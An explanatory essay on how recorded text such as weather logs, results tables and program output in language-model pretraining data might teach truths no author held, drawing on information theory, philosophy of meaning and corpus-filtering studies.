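# Tables, logs, measurements and program outputs in language-model training data: text fixed by the world, not by an author's beliefs

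## Two ways the world reaches a page of text

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers collect an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words, parts of words, or a digit or two. They then adjust the program until it predicts each token well from the tokens before it, a task called next-token prediction. The first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, applies this task to the whole collection. Later stages turn the model into an assistant that answers questions.

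Most pretraining text exists because somebody thought something and wrote it down, but some of it records values that nobody's opinion decides, such as a weather station's temperature readings, a football league's final scores or a program's output. It is hard to say whether these values can teach a model true things that none of the writers knew, and stating the question precisely requires a few definitions.

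*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The training penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for certainty. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average loss.

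The loss in that formula depends only on the probability the model gave to the next token on the page, whether or not the text is true. If a web page reads "the capital of Australia is Sydney", a model that gave a high probability to "Canberra" takes a larger loss at the last word than one that gave a high probability to "Sydney". What a model can learn about the world therefore depends on how the world affected which token was written.

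### From the world to a belief to the text

An opinion columnist sees a little of the world, forms a view and writes it up. Andreas models this kind of writing in three steps. First, an author with beliefs B and desires D is drawn from a population. The author then forms an intention I to communicate something, with probability p(I | B, D), and finally produces an utterance U, with probability p(U | I). The training data is a collection of such utterances, and the language model is a smoothed version of their distribution.

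The state of the world shapes B but does not appear in either of the later steps. If the world changed while the columnist's beliefs and desires stayed the same, the column would stay the same too. Text like this is authored text, meaning that its content passes through somebody's beliefs before anyone writes it.

Andreas built a toy version, an encyclopedia with three types of author, to see what a model learns from it. Some authors believe a set of propositions A, some believe a different set B, and some believe both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network on them, without labels for authorship. When the network wrote articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and the remaining 36% fitted only an author who believes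 both sets. A linear model could predict the author type from the network's internal state after five tokens with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the A-type average, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

So the network had learned who was writing and what such a person would write next. It could not have learned whether A or B was true, because nothing in the 10,000 articles was evidence either way. The example is artificial in this respect. Real authors' beliefs mostly respond to the world, so their text indirectly carries a good deal of information about it.

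Andreas briefly acknowledges in a footnote that real training collections also contain text from automated processes with no intention behind them. The weather logs are text of this kind.

### From the world to an instrument to the text

In a weather log, air warms a sensor, the sensor's resistance changes, a circuit turns the resistance into a number, and a program writes the number next to a timestamp. This is recorded text, in which an instrument, an event or a computation determines the tokens, rather than the writer's beliefs.

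According to the philosopher Fred Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal r carries the information that s is F when the probability that s is F is 1 given r and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 without r. His thermometer carries information about the temperature of his room but not yours, even if both rooms are at 72°F, because it would have read differently had his room been colder. The information is on the dial or the printed page whether or not anyone looks.

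He also held that perfect copies preserve information, which he called the xerox principle. This matters because training data consists largely of copies of copies. The agency's web page copies the station's file, and the scraper copies the web page. The principle is also why he insisted on a probability of 1. If each of two links in a chain is 91% reliable, end-to-end reliability can drop to about 83%.

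By that standard an imperfect thermometer carries no information about the temperature, which seems too harsh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a less strict example. Twelve tree rings mean twelve years of growth provided that conditions were normal, but in a terrible season the tree may add no ring. A predictor needs only a statistical dependence between the world and the tokens, because it can use any such dependence to lower its loss.

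In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues use one analogy for both chains. They compare pretraining to predicting what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole path from the world to the internet to the scraped, filtered and tokenized dataset. The model has no access to anything that never passes through this camera. They also doubt that a capable model could predict text by modelling authors alone, since what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings. This is a fair reason not to separate authored and recorded text too sharply, because knowledge of the world helps to predict both.

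Recorded text, like camera footage, is free of the writer's mistaken beliefs, but a bad instrument can still spoil it. Hubinger and colleagues borrow the example of a camera that guards a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the footage looks the same as before. A model can therefore predict the footage correctly without revealing whether the diamond is still there. Similarly, a thermometer in direct sun accurately records its own temperature rather than the air's.

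### Sorting six examples

A rough test for telling the two chains apart is whether the tokens would change if the writer's beliefs changed but the world stayed the same. Few documents pass or fail as a whole, so it makes more sense to apply the test to individual tokens.

| Text | What fixes the key tokens | Where people's beliefs come in |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer log | Air temperature at the sensor, plus instrument error | Choice of site, units and format |
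| Results table in a paper | Measurements and the calculations on them | Choice of experiment and of which rows to print |
| Football score | Goals in the match | The referee's decisions |
| Program's printed output | The code and its input | The writing of the code |
| Chess game | The rules fix which moves are legal | The players choose among the legal moves |
| Survey of opinions | A count of the answers | The answers themselves |

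Program output is the clearest case of recorded text. A program that adds up the primes below a million prints 37550402023, whatever its programmer expected. A results table is a less clear case. An honest researcher who expected a large effect and measured a small one reports the small one, so the digits count as recorded text. But the same researcher may leave out an experiment that failed, and the discussion below the table is entirely authored text.

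In football a goal counts when the referee gives it, so the score depends on one person's belief about whether the ball crossed the line. The reporter who files the score afterwards adds no such belief. Text isn't authored just because a person helped produce it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes a station employee who reads a list of departures over a loudspeaker without caring whether any passenger believes it. A clerk who copies temperatures from a dial into a ledger is in much the same position.

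A survey is easy to misclassify because it is recorded text about people's beliefs. If 70% of respondents call a vaccine unsafe, the pollster's own view of the vaccine does not affect that figure. A model would need a lot of information about public opinion to predict such tables perfectly, but it might need none about the vaccine itself.

Each move in the chess game depends on both the rules and the player's beliefs. Given the position, the rules determine which moves are legal and whether the king is in checkmate. The player then chooses a legal move based on what they believe is strong.

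### Measles and the bus bell

Grice (1957) drew a version of this distinction in *Meaning*, contrasting "those spots mean measles" with "those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full". Someone who says the first can't sensibly add that the patient hasn't got measles, but someone who says the second can add that the bus isn't in fact full because the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the bell non-natural. The stock example of natural meaning in later accounts, including the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that smoke means fire, which is true in this sense only if there was a fire.

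In Grice's analysis of non-natural meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) summarizes it, what a speaker means on an occasion depends entirely on the speaker's intentions. Grice illustrates this by comparing a photograph of Mr. Y being too familiar with Mrs. X to a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would have its effect on Mr. X even if he came across it by accident, but the drawing's effect depends on whether he thinks the artist is telling him something or just doodling. A weather log works like the photograph, and an opinion column works like the drawing.

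Logs don't fit Grice's category of natural meaning perfectly, because they are written in digits, which have their meaning by convention, while spots and smoke are not written in anything. Cole argues in *Natural Meaning for Natural Language* that instruments which display readings in conventional symbols blur Grice's distinction between natural and non-natural meaning. Grice himself had trouble classifying traffic lights. A red light meant that the traffic was to stop, and it would be odd to say that somebody meant this by it, but somebody's intentions were clearly involved somehow. It is sensible to read a log as having both kinds of meaning at once. By convention, "14.2" stands for a temperature in Celsius, but the log has 14.2 at that line instead of 9.6 because of the weather.

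Philosophers still debate whether prediction alone can give a model internal states that are about the weather, rather than just the digits that record it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that in limited domains, pretraining by itself may select for internal states that are about the world, and that this requires neither a body nor a camera.

### How the idea reached language models

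The question took its present form in 2022 and 2023, largely in online discussion of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. One starting point was a thought experiment about a model trained to predict news articles from their publication dates, or the outcomes of actions in described situations. A model that did this very well would have to contain more knowledge about how events turn out than the people who wrote the articles had. Participants recognized from the start that extracting this knowledge would be a problem, since it might never connect to ordinary statements in language.

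One objection is that the training data is a jumble of unreliable and contradictory opinions, so a model that imitates it well learns a good model of nonsense. The reply was that plenty of text on the internet reports on reality, with log files and research papers as the main examples, and that a model will predict such text better if it has learned the structure of the world. Research papers only partly fit this description, because they are mostly argument, with some recorded text in the tables.

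By 2023 a more precise version of the argument rested on the difference between producing a text and predicting it. An experimenter can write the results section by running the experiment, without foreseeing the results, but a model has to predict those numbers from the methods section. The extreme case is a list of hashes, each followed by its plaintext. A hash function turns a piece of text into a string of characters in a way that is quick to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The person who makes the list picks a plaintext, computes the hash and prints the hash first, so a model reading from left to right has to reverse the function to predict the plaintext. Predicting a text can therefore require more than its author knows. However, a task can reward a skill that no model ever acquires, and the hash list is a good candidate for that, because a model gets almost no reward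 during training for being nearly right about a plaintext.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from the results of its actions), disputes that the data supplies any check against reality. He said in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* that there is "no ground truth in large language models", because they make no prediction about what will happen next. Patel objected that you can ask a model what a user is likely to say. A better answer, at least for pretraining, is that the model predicts each token and the actual token then corrects the prediction. In a weather log, that correction reflects what a sensor read, not just what somebody wrote, as in an opinion column. Sutton's complaint has more force against a finished model in conversation, because its internal numbers no longer change in response to what users say.

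### One claim in three strengths

A truth no author holds is a true statement that nobody who contributed to the training data believed or had worked out. The weakest claim about recorded text is that it is one signal that can push a model toward such truths during pretraining. A stronger claim is that it is the main signal, and the strongest is that it is the only one.

The three claims need very different evidence. One well-documented case in which a model learned from records something that no contributor knew would show that recorded text is one signal. If a model learned such a thing from authored text even once, that would refute the claim that recorded text is the only signal. The claim that it is the main signal is harder to test, because it requires comparing how much models learn from each kind of text, and there is no agreed unit for counting truths.

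The causal chains alone do not prove the boldest claim. Authored text depends on the world only through beliefs, but it draws on the beliefs of all the authors together, so it can imply facts that no author believed. One author may know that a river floods the valley road whenever it passes three metres, and another that it passed three metres on Tuesday. Their statements jointly imply that the road flooded, even if nobody has made the connection.

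Whether a truth is contingent or entailed also matters. A contingent truth is one that somebody or something has to observe, such as yesterday's rainfall, a football score or an event in a news story. An entailed truth follows from rules or code already given, such as the legal moves in a chess position, the hash of a given plaintext or the output of a program that nobody has run.

Dretske's definition counts a signal as informative only if the receiver's prior knowledge left the matter open, which gives strange results for entailed truths. If the receiver already has a program's code and input, the output has probability 1 before the program prints anything, so the printout carries no information. That is right for a reasoner with unlimited time but wrong for a model that can do only so much computation per token, because the printout may contain something the model could not have worked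 out.

The word "only" therefore needs a different test for each kind of truth. For a contingent truth, some observation has to get into the data, so the test is whether authors' scattered beliefs can supply it, as with the flooded road, or whether a record is needed. Authors may have already supplied everything necessary for an entailed truth by writing down the rules, so the test is whether a model can derive it without having seen recorded answers.

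## What a wrong belief costs a predictor

One author's text can reveal no more about the world than that author's beliefs do. Suppose a columnist's only belief about the local climate is a yes or no on whether summers are getting hotter. That belief holds at most one bit of information about the weather, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A reader of a thousand columns based on it still learns at most one bit about the weather, because the weather affected the columns only through the belief.

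The general rule is the data-processing inequality. Let W be the state of the world, B one author's beliefs and T the text. The mutual information I(W;T) is the amount that the text reveals about the world. If W affects T only through B, then

I(W;T) ≤ I(W;B).

To prove this, we calculate in two ways how much the belief B and the text T together reveal about the world W. If we learn the belief first, we gain I(W;B), and the text then adds nothing because it depends on the world only through the belief. If we read the text first, we gain I(W;T), and the belief may then add more. The total is the same either way, so the text alone can't reveal more about the world than the belief does.

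*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) uses this inequality to argue against language models. If an analyst reduces an insurer's loss triangle (a table of claims by year) to one sentence, no model trained on such sentences can recover the rest of the table. That is correct, but it is an objection only to models trained on descriptions alone, and pretraining text also includes some tables.

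The inequality also holds for a thermometer log, with the sensor's reading in place of the belief. A sensor in direct sun therefore limits what its log can reveal about the air. But no belief stands between the air and the digits, and every new line of the log comes from a new contact with the air. A thousand more readings can raise the limit, while a thousand more columns from the same unchanged belief can't. (This limit applies to one author at a time, not to many authors together.)

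### Splitting the loss in two

To see what training does with a wrong belief, it helps to split the average loss into two parts:

average loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

Here p is how often each token actually follows a given context, and q is the probability the model gives it. The entropy H(p) is the loss that remains even when q equals p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is the extra loss from any mismatch. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interpreted the loss curves of large models this way for several kinds of data.

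The frequencies in p are those of the training text, which depend on the weather if the text is a weather log and on the writers if it is prose.

### A thermometer and a football league

Suppose a station's temperatures follow a bell curve with an average of 20.0 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, but everyone in town believes the average is 21.0. If a model predicts the temperature log using the town's average and the correct standard deviation, its loss on a reading x is (x − 21)²/(2·2²) plus a constant. A model that uses the true average has a loss of (x − 20)²/(2·2²) plus the same constant. Both losses use natural logarithms, so they are measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

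Over many readings, (x − 20)² averages 4, which is the variance. (x − 21)² averages 5, the variance plus the square of the one-degree error. So the wrong belief raises the average loss by (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125 nats, or about 0.18 bits, per reading. A two-degree error would raise it by four times as much. The increase is larger when the weather varies less. With a standard deviation of half a degree, the one-degree error would add 2 nats per reading.

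But if every page of prose about the same station that mentions the average gives it as 21, then 21 is the best prediction there, even though it is false. A model that gave 21 only a 5% chance because it is false would lose 3.0 nats at each mention, which is 24 times the loss the false belief causes per reading in the log.

The numbers are smaller for football. Suppose that home teams win 54% of matches and that fans believe they win 60%. If a model knows only which team is at home, it can't avoid a loss of about 0.995 bits on whether that team wins, because a 54% chance is nearly a coin toss. Predicting 60% adds

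0.54·log₂(0.54/0.60) + 0.46·log₂(0.46/0.40) ≈ 0.011 bits,

which is about 1% more.

Training can still correct such a small error, because the corrections from different matches don't balance. Each result pushes the model's prediction (strictly, its log-odds) in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the predicted probability. At 60%, a home win pushes the prediction up by 0.40 and any other result pushes it down by 0.60. Over 100 typical matches, 54 of them home wins, the upward pushes total 54 × 0.40 = 21.6 and the downward pushes total 46 × 0.60 = 27.6, so the prediction falls. At 54% the two totals are equal and it stops falling.

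A single match is almost no evidence either way. Over a league season of 380 matches, the true figure fits the results better by about 4 bits on average, but in roughly one season out of eight the false figure fits better by luck. Over 10,000 matches the average advantage is 107 bits, and luck will almost never reverse it. Each item therefore pulls the predictor only slightly toward the truth, but the effect adds up over many items. If only a dozen lines in the whole training set bear on a fact, the pull toward it will be very weak.

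Real models seem to end up close to the frequencies in their text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports that recalibrating the probabilities of 45 pretrained models lowered the loss by less than 0.34%, so there was little to correct. This is weaker evidence about any particular fact, because errors can cancel out. Suppose two kinds of event come up equally often in the text, and one happens 54% of the time and the other 66%. A model that gives both 60% looks perfectly calibrated on average.

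### Noise that no model can remove

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that the noise floor, H(p), equals the loss of the best possible predictor. A larger model can approach this floor but can't get below it.

For ordinary web text the noise floor is fairly low. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a working estimate of 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. Measurements can be much noisier. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 180 million jets, sprays of particles from proton collisions, from the public data of the CMS experiment at CERN. They turned each particle into one of 32,768 tokens, so a uniform guess has a loss of 10.40 nats. They estimate that 7.19 of those nats, or 69%, are noise. In a well-known study of language with a similar vocabulary size, the share is 16%. At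 the noise floor, predicting the next token in a jet is as uncertain as choosing among 1,330 equally likely tokens, compared with about five in language.

The smallest of the main jet models had 25,000 parameters, not counting the layers that convert tokens into internal values and back, yet it captured 98.4% of what Amram and colleagues estimate any model could learn. The remaining 1.6% still mattered, because as the loss fell, the generated jets came closer to real ones on a combined measure of five physical properties, including mass, that the models had not been given directly. Some of the apparent noise may come from the format, which lists particles by momentum rather than following how the jet branches as it forms. A better order might make each particle easier to predict.

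The floor also depends on the preceding text. The 0.995 bits in the football example apply to a bare list of results. If a match report comes first, a model can predict the result line almost perfectly by copying the score from the report, and it then learns nothing about home advantage from that line.

### Structure that costs too much to compute

Some tokens look like noise to a model but contain none, such as the plaintexts in a list of hashes. Trying every candidate would reveal each plaintext, but a model can't do that much computation per token.

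Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure that accounts for this limit. They consider every program that can predict the data within a given time and choose the one with the smallest sum of program length and loss on the data, both measured in bits. That program's length is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner with this much time can extract. Its loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data the learner has to treat as noise.

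Pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short seed into a long string that looks random, are the extreme case. Finzi and colleagues prove that a learner whose running time grows only as a power of the input length finds almost no structure in the output and nearly the maximum amount of noise, even though the whole string follows from the seed. (The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.)

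They also trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that a fixed rule updates repeatedly, so every output is an entailed truth. The models had to predict the row after 48 updates. They quickly learned rule 15, whose patterns are periodic, and kept improving slowly on rule 54, which mixes order and disorder. They made no progress on rule 30.

Rule 30 is easier to predict with fewer updates, but then the order of the text matters. After eight updates, a model could predict the final row from the starting row as well as is theoretically possible, but did consistently worse at predicting the starting row from the final one. For the same reason, a list that gives two large primes and then their product is much easier to predict than one that gives the product first. In another test, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells, and the computation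 needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. The loss rewards a model for finding entailed truths like these, but finding them can still take more computation than the model has.

### Why late digits teach so little

A number like 0.4271 is split into several tokens. *MoMaTune* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen and Mistral models use one token per digit, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 group up to three digits together. Under both schemes, the loss at each token depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct token. The size of the numerical error has no effect on it, even though adding one to the first decimal of 0.4271 changes the value by 23.4% and adding one to the fourth changes it by only 0.0234%.

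This has a large effect in the temperature example. Suppose the log gives readings to the nearest tenth of a degree, with one token per digit. The noise floor is then about 4.4 nats per reading. The last digit accounts for 2.3 of them, more than half, because the ten possible tenths within any one degree are almost equally likely. But it carries almost no information about the average, and accounts for only about 0.003 of the 0.125 nats that the false belief adds to the loss. Nearly two thirds of that added loss falls on the first digit, because about half of the readings are below 20 and a model that puts the average at 21 gives such readings a probability of only about 30%.

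Later digits also take more data to learn. *Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) shows that predicting a number digit by digit amounts to fitting a histogram with ever narrower bars. In binary, each further digit doubles the number of bars. This cuts the error from coarse bars to a quarter of its size, but doubles the error from too few examples in each bar. With 16,384 examples from a bell-shaped distribution, the best trade-off was about five binary digits (32 bars), or about one and a half decimal digits. With very few examples, the paper's models did better than this analysis predicts, perhaps because training tends to produce smooth curves.

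Pretrained models are not very sensitive to which digits in a number matter most. Lyu and colleagues changed single digits in particle-physics records and measured how far each model's internal summary of the record moved. In seven pretrained models, changing the first digit moved the summary only 1.1 to 2.1 times as far as changing the fourth, although it changed the value 1,000 times as much. When they trained one of the smaller models on numerical records with ordinary next-token prediction, this ratio rose from 2.1 to 13.8. So a model can learn from the standard loss that leading digits matter more, given enough records.

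All this applies to measurements, but late digits in computed values aren't noise. The last digit of a product, for example, is the easiest to work out because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors.

### True in the table, false in the prose

A more basic problem would remain even without noise and with unlimited computation. Suppose a model learns from league tables that home teams win exactly 54% of matches, but also trains on thousands of articles in which fans and pundits write 60%. The model can easily tell a table from an article, so it can make the best possible prediction in both by predicting home wins at a rate of 54% in tables and the figure "60%" in articles.

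The loss is a sum over tokens, and no term in it compares the model's predictions in one document with its predictions in another. A model that contradicts itself in this way can therefore have the lowest possible loss, and correcting the error in its prose would raise that loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the related point that large training collections often contain factual errors, which models fresh from pretraining may reproduce.

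Something besides the loss would have to connect the two predictions. Limited capacity could do so, if the model saved space by using a single internal estimate for both tables and prose. But a popular error takes up very little capacity, because the model only has to store one extra fact, that people write 60%. An experiment in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) also gives little reason to expect consistent errors to disappear by themselves. When right and wrong answers were equally common, the largest model in the main test gave the right ones 59% of the probability if the errors were random, but did not favour them if the errors followed one consistent rule.

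### Prediction aims at the corpus

A 2025 argument about pretraining generalised this problem into an objection to the idea that a good enough predictor would know everything. Pretraining fits a model to the distribution of text in its corpus, and larger models fit that distribution better. If a model had somehow solved AI alignment and a user typed "The solution to alignment is:", writing a working solution would be a bad prediction, because nobody on today's internet follows those words with one.

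According to this argument, cleverer prompts don't help much. A user could pretend to quote a textbook from 2050, but pages that start like that probably come from eccentric forums or discussions of prompting. Later training on questions and answers makes the model predict an imaginary person who answers questions instead of the internet's writers, but that person isn't omniscient either. Better prediction brings a model closer to the truth at first, because what people write mostly matches the truth, but eventually it only teaches the model people's mistakes in more detail.

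Recorded text partly solves this problem, because outcomes in a weather log or a list of results have the same distribution as in the world, apart from instrument errors and gaps in the record. As a model gets better at predicting such text, its estimates keep getting closer to the truth, and it can arrive at 54% even if nobody believes that figure. A user can also avoid the prompting problem by starting a table of fixtures instead of asking a question, then reading the model's estimate from the probabilities it gives to the results.

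But no table contains the solution to alignment, and the answers to many important questions aren't recorded in any format. Sceptics also point out that a given body of text is often compatible with many explanations of what caused it, which is why scientists run experiments instead of only observing. Tables of experimental results help because they record what happened when somebody intervened, but a model can't choose the next experiment during pretraining.

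The sceptics' hardest point to answer is about access to what a model has learned. They accept that models probably contain some discoveries that nobody has written down, and recorded text makes this more plausible. But a model that has learned the right figure from tables will still write the popular one wherever the popular one is more likely to appear.

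## How much recorded text reaches the training data, and in what condition

What a model learns from records depends on how many it is trained on and how accurate they are. A single temperature reading, for example, only slightly corrects a false belief about the average. Developers don't sort training data into authored and recorded text, so any estimate of the recorded share has to start from categories that researchers drew up for other purposes.

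### About 2% of web text

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured the category closest to this report's subject, "Structured Data". They took 1.64 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed junk and duplicates until 200 billion tokens remained. A large language model sorted sample pages into 24 formats, and a small model trained on those labels then classified the whole corpus. "Structured Data" made up 2.1% of the corpus, or about 4.2 billion tokens, compared with 22.9% for personal blogs and 9.0% for news articles.

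Many developers then apply a quality filter, but this changes the share of structured data only a little. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a model rates as educational, and it raised the share to 2.8%. DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, and it lowered the share to 1.8%. Wettig and colleagues also searched for the mix of formats that would most improve scores on two popular benchmarks. The mix they predicted would do best had only 1.4% structured data, so a developer who tunes a corpus to such benchmarks has a reason to cut tables.

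The true share of recorded text could be higher or lower than 2.1%. The category covers any page with many entries of the same structure, including glossaries and dictionaries, which people write from what they believe words mean. But each page gets only one label, for its most prominent format, so a results table inside a research paper counts as academic writing and a score inside a match report counts as news. The small model also makes mistakes. On pages where the large model was confident, the two agreed 92% of the time overall but only 81% in the worst format. Such errors could matter a lot for a category this small.

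### Most tabular data is on GitHub

Far more tabular data exists than these web pages contain. For *TabLib*, Eggert, Huo and colleagues (2023) extracted 627 million tables, about 69 tebibytes, from one Common Crawl snapshot and from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Only about 201 million were distinct, partly because people copy popular datasets from project to project. Common Crawl supplied 37% of the tables but 1% of the bytes.

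Tables on GitHub are much bigger than those on web pages. Hulsebos, Demiralp and Groth (2023), in *GitTables*, found 92 million CSV files (plain text with commas between the values) on GitHub in February 2022. In their sample of a million tables from such files, the average table had 142 rows and 12 columns. The average in a large collection of web tables was 11 rows and 4 columns, and a table that short is more likely to be a summary than a log.

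Only some of this is recorded text. When Eggert and colleagues had GPT-3.5 sort a sample of tables by subject, most of the GitHub tables concerned software, and many of those were documentation. The web tables were mostly about shopping, internet services and calendars. Shops decide what to charge, and calendars follow convention. About a third of all columns held numbers, but some of those numbers would have been prices and identifiers.

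### What code corpora leave out

Code is a large part of many training sets. According to *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), it makes up 13.4% of the tokens in Dolma, an open English corpus. But developers who collect code from GitHub deliberately leave out most of the data files stored next to it.

In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) report removing files with more than 100,000 lines, which are probably data or machine-generated code, and nearly all files in which letters made up less than 25% of the characters. A weather log with lines such as "2023-06-01 12:00, 14.2, 61, 1013" would fail the letter test because those lines contain no letters. They also removed JSON and YAML files, two common formats for structured data, if they were longer than 512 lines. They kept plain-text files only if they had names like "readme", "notes" or "todo", so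 they would have removed a log named "station.txt".

Other developers make similar choices. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) leaves CSV files, JSON files and Python error reports out of its code collection, along with any file that is at least 75% digits. *MidTool* (2026) excludes logs by their file extension, and *CIDR* (2026) excludes files that contain only data. These rules make sense for a developer who wants a model to write code, because most of the loss on a long column of measurements comes from noise that no model can predict.

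Some program output still gets through. Users often paste error messages into GitHub discussion threads. Lozhkov and colleagues cut the middle out of comments longer than 100 lines but kept the last 20 lines, where the error usually appears. They also deleted comments by bots, which often report automated test results.

The best source of program output in these collections is probably the Jupyter notebook, a document that combines prose, code and the results of running the code. *StarCoder* (2023) kept notebooks as sequences of text, code and outputs, separated by special markers. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists only 13 gigabytes of notebooks in the StarCoder collection, about 1.5% of the total, alongside 783 gigabytes of code, 54 of discussion threads and 32 of recorded code changes. If Dolma's code had the same proportions, notebooks would make up about 0.2% of the whole corpus, and their outputs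 even less.

Some developers don't keep the outputs at all. *MidTool* converts notebooks to Python text files, a format that normally holds only the code and comments. *Training and Evaluating a Jupyter Notebook Data Science Assistant* (2022) describes a corpus of 9.06 million notebooks and counts 10.3 billion tokens of prose and 16.9 billion of code, but none of output. (Developers can also run programs specifically to make execution traces for training, which avoids these losses.)

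A reasonable guess is that recorded text makes up a few percent of a typical corpus, though it could easily be less than 1%. Even 1% would be at least 140 billion tokens, since Langlais and colleagues report that recent well-documented models trained on 14 to 36 trillion. By comparison, the 10,000 football results that would correct the fans' false belief about home advantage might take 200,000 tokens. A corpus probably includes enough records on popular subjects such as football, but it may include none from a particular river gauge.

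### What extractors do to a table

Web pages lose recorded text at an earlier step, when a program called an extractor converts their HTML (the code a browser uses to display a page) to plain text and removes menus and adverts. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three extractors used to build well-known training sets.

The extractor jusText splits a page into blocks and keeps or discards each one based on its length, its links and how often it contains common words such as "the" and "of". A column of temperatures contains no such words, and jusText generally removes tables altogether. In one example, a medical paper on infectious disease, it removed a data table that two other extractors, trafilatura and resiliparse, kept. Trafilatura is meant to preserve rows and columns but sometimes loses the contents of cells. Resiliparse puts spaces between cells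 and sometimes runs columns together.

To see how much this matters, Li and colleagues collected web pages with substantial data tables and trained 7-billion-parameter models on 20% table pages and 80% general web text. Only the extractor used on the table pages differed between models. They tested the models on WikiTableQuestions, in which a model receives a table from Wikipedia and answers a question about it.

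| Table pages in the training mix | Training tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 276 billion | 1.1 |
| 20%, extracted with jusText | 138 billion | 1.6 |
| 20%, extracted with trafilatura | 138 billion | 3.7 |
| 20%, extracted with resiliparse | 138 billion | 11.9 |

The model without table pages trained on twice as many tokens, so scale can't explain why resiliparse did so much better. Li and colleagues couldn't repeat the larger runs, so the gap between 1.1 and 1.6 may be chance. The test also measures only whether a model can read a table in its prompt. It doesn't show that the model remembers any tables from training or has worked out anything from them.

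The same table pages also helped when Li and colleagues added them in the final stage of a model's training. The model's score on the table test rose from 5.0 to 22.4, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 63.7 to 62.7. Llama 3, a model of similar size from Meta, scored 29.3 on the table test.

*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a better extractor, built around a small language model that labels each block of a page as main content or not. In a test on 545 pages rich in code, formulas and tables, its code blocks scored 0.91 for similarity to a human-checked version, where 1 is a perfect match. Trafilatura scored 0.13 and resiliparse 0.06. For table structure, the scores were 0.74, 0.34 and 0.02, in the same order.

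Resiliparse therefore comes last in the test by Ma and colleagues and first in the test by Li and colleagues, probably because Ma and colleagues score structure. Resiliparse often drops the marks that show where a code block starts and ends, and it separates table cells only with spaces, so it gets a very low score even when the contents survive. For learning from records, keeping the numbers probably matters more than keeping the layout tidy. Layout still matters when it carries meaning, as indentation does in Python code, and trafilatura often strips that indentation.

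### Pages with too few words

After extracting the text, developers apply simple rules to remove junk, and these tend to remove pages full of numbers too. Google's C4 corpus, from 2020, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, which table rows rarely do. The widely used rules that DeepMind published in 2021 with its Gopher model require that at least 80% of the words on a page contain a letter and that the page include at least two common English words from a short list. An hourly weather log fails both tests unless the page also contains a lot of prose.

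People who try to save tables also prefer those that come with prose. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to pick useful tables, with Wikipedia and government sites as good examples. They wanted tables with explanatory text around them, so their bad examples included website traffic figures and AccuWeather forecasts. Similarly, Ma and colleagues' guidelines told human annotators to favour writing by people and exclude automatic details such as timestamps and view counts. Timestamps are themselves recorded text, and without them a reader can't tell which day a measurement belongs to.

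Many scientific tables never reach a web-page extractor. Langlais and colleagues point out that general web crawls mostly collect HTML, which for a research paper often means only the abstract. In those cases the crawl collects the paper's conclusions without the tables, which are in the PDF. *Common Corpus* tries to correct this by collecting PDFs directly. It includes over 23 billion tokens of financial documents, a little more than 1% of the corpus.

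Summaries are more likely than raw logs to reach the training data. Losing the logs matters less for simple facts, because one cell in a climate table can hold the average of thirty years of readings. But somebody calculated that average and could read it, so it is something an author could know. Facts that no author knows are more likely to be in the raw rows, such as a link between Monday's air pressure and Tuesday's rain that nobody thought to look for.

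### Copying errors

The surviving records have often been handled by people, who sometimes introduce errors. A nurse reading blood pressure from a dial may round to the nearest ten, and a model trained on the results will learn to predict a final zero that comes from the rounding, not from the patient's blood pressure. Scanning books introduces other errors, which Langlais and colleagues had to build tools to correct. A reader can usually tell from context that "tbe" should be "the", but can seldom tell that 14.2 should be 14.7.

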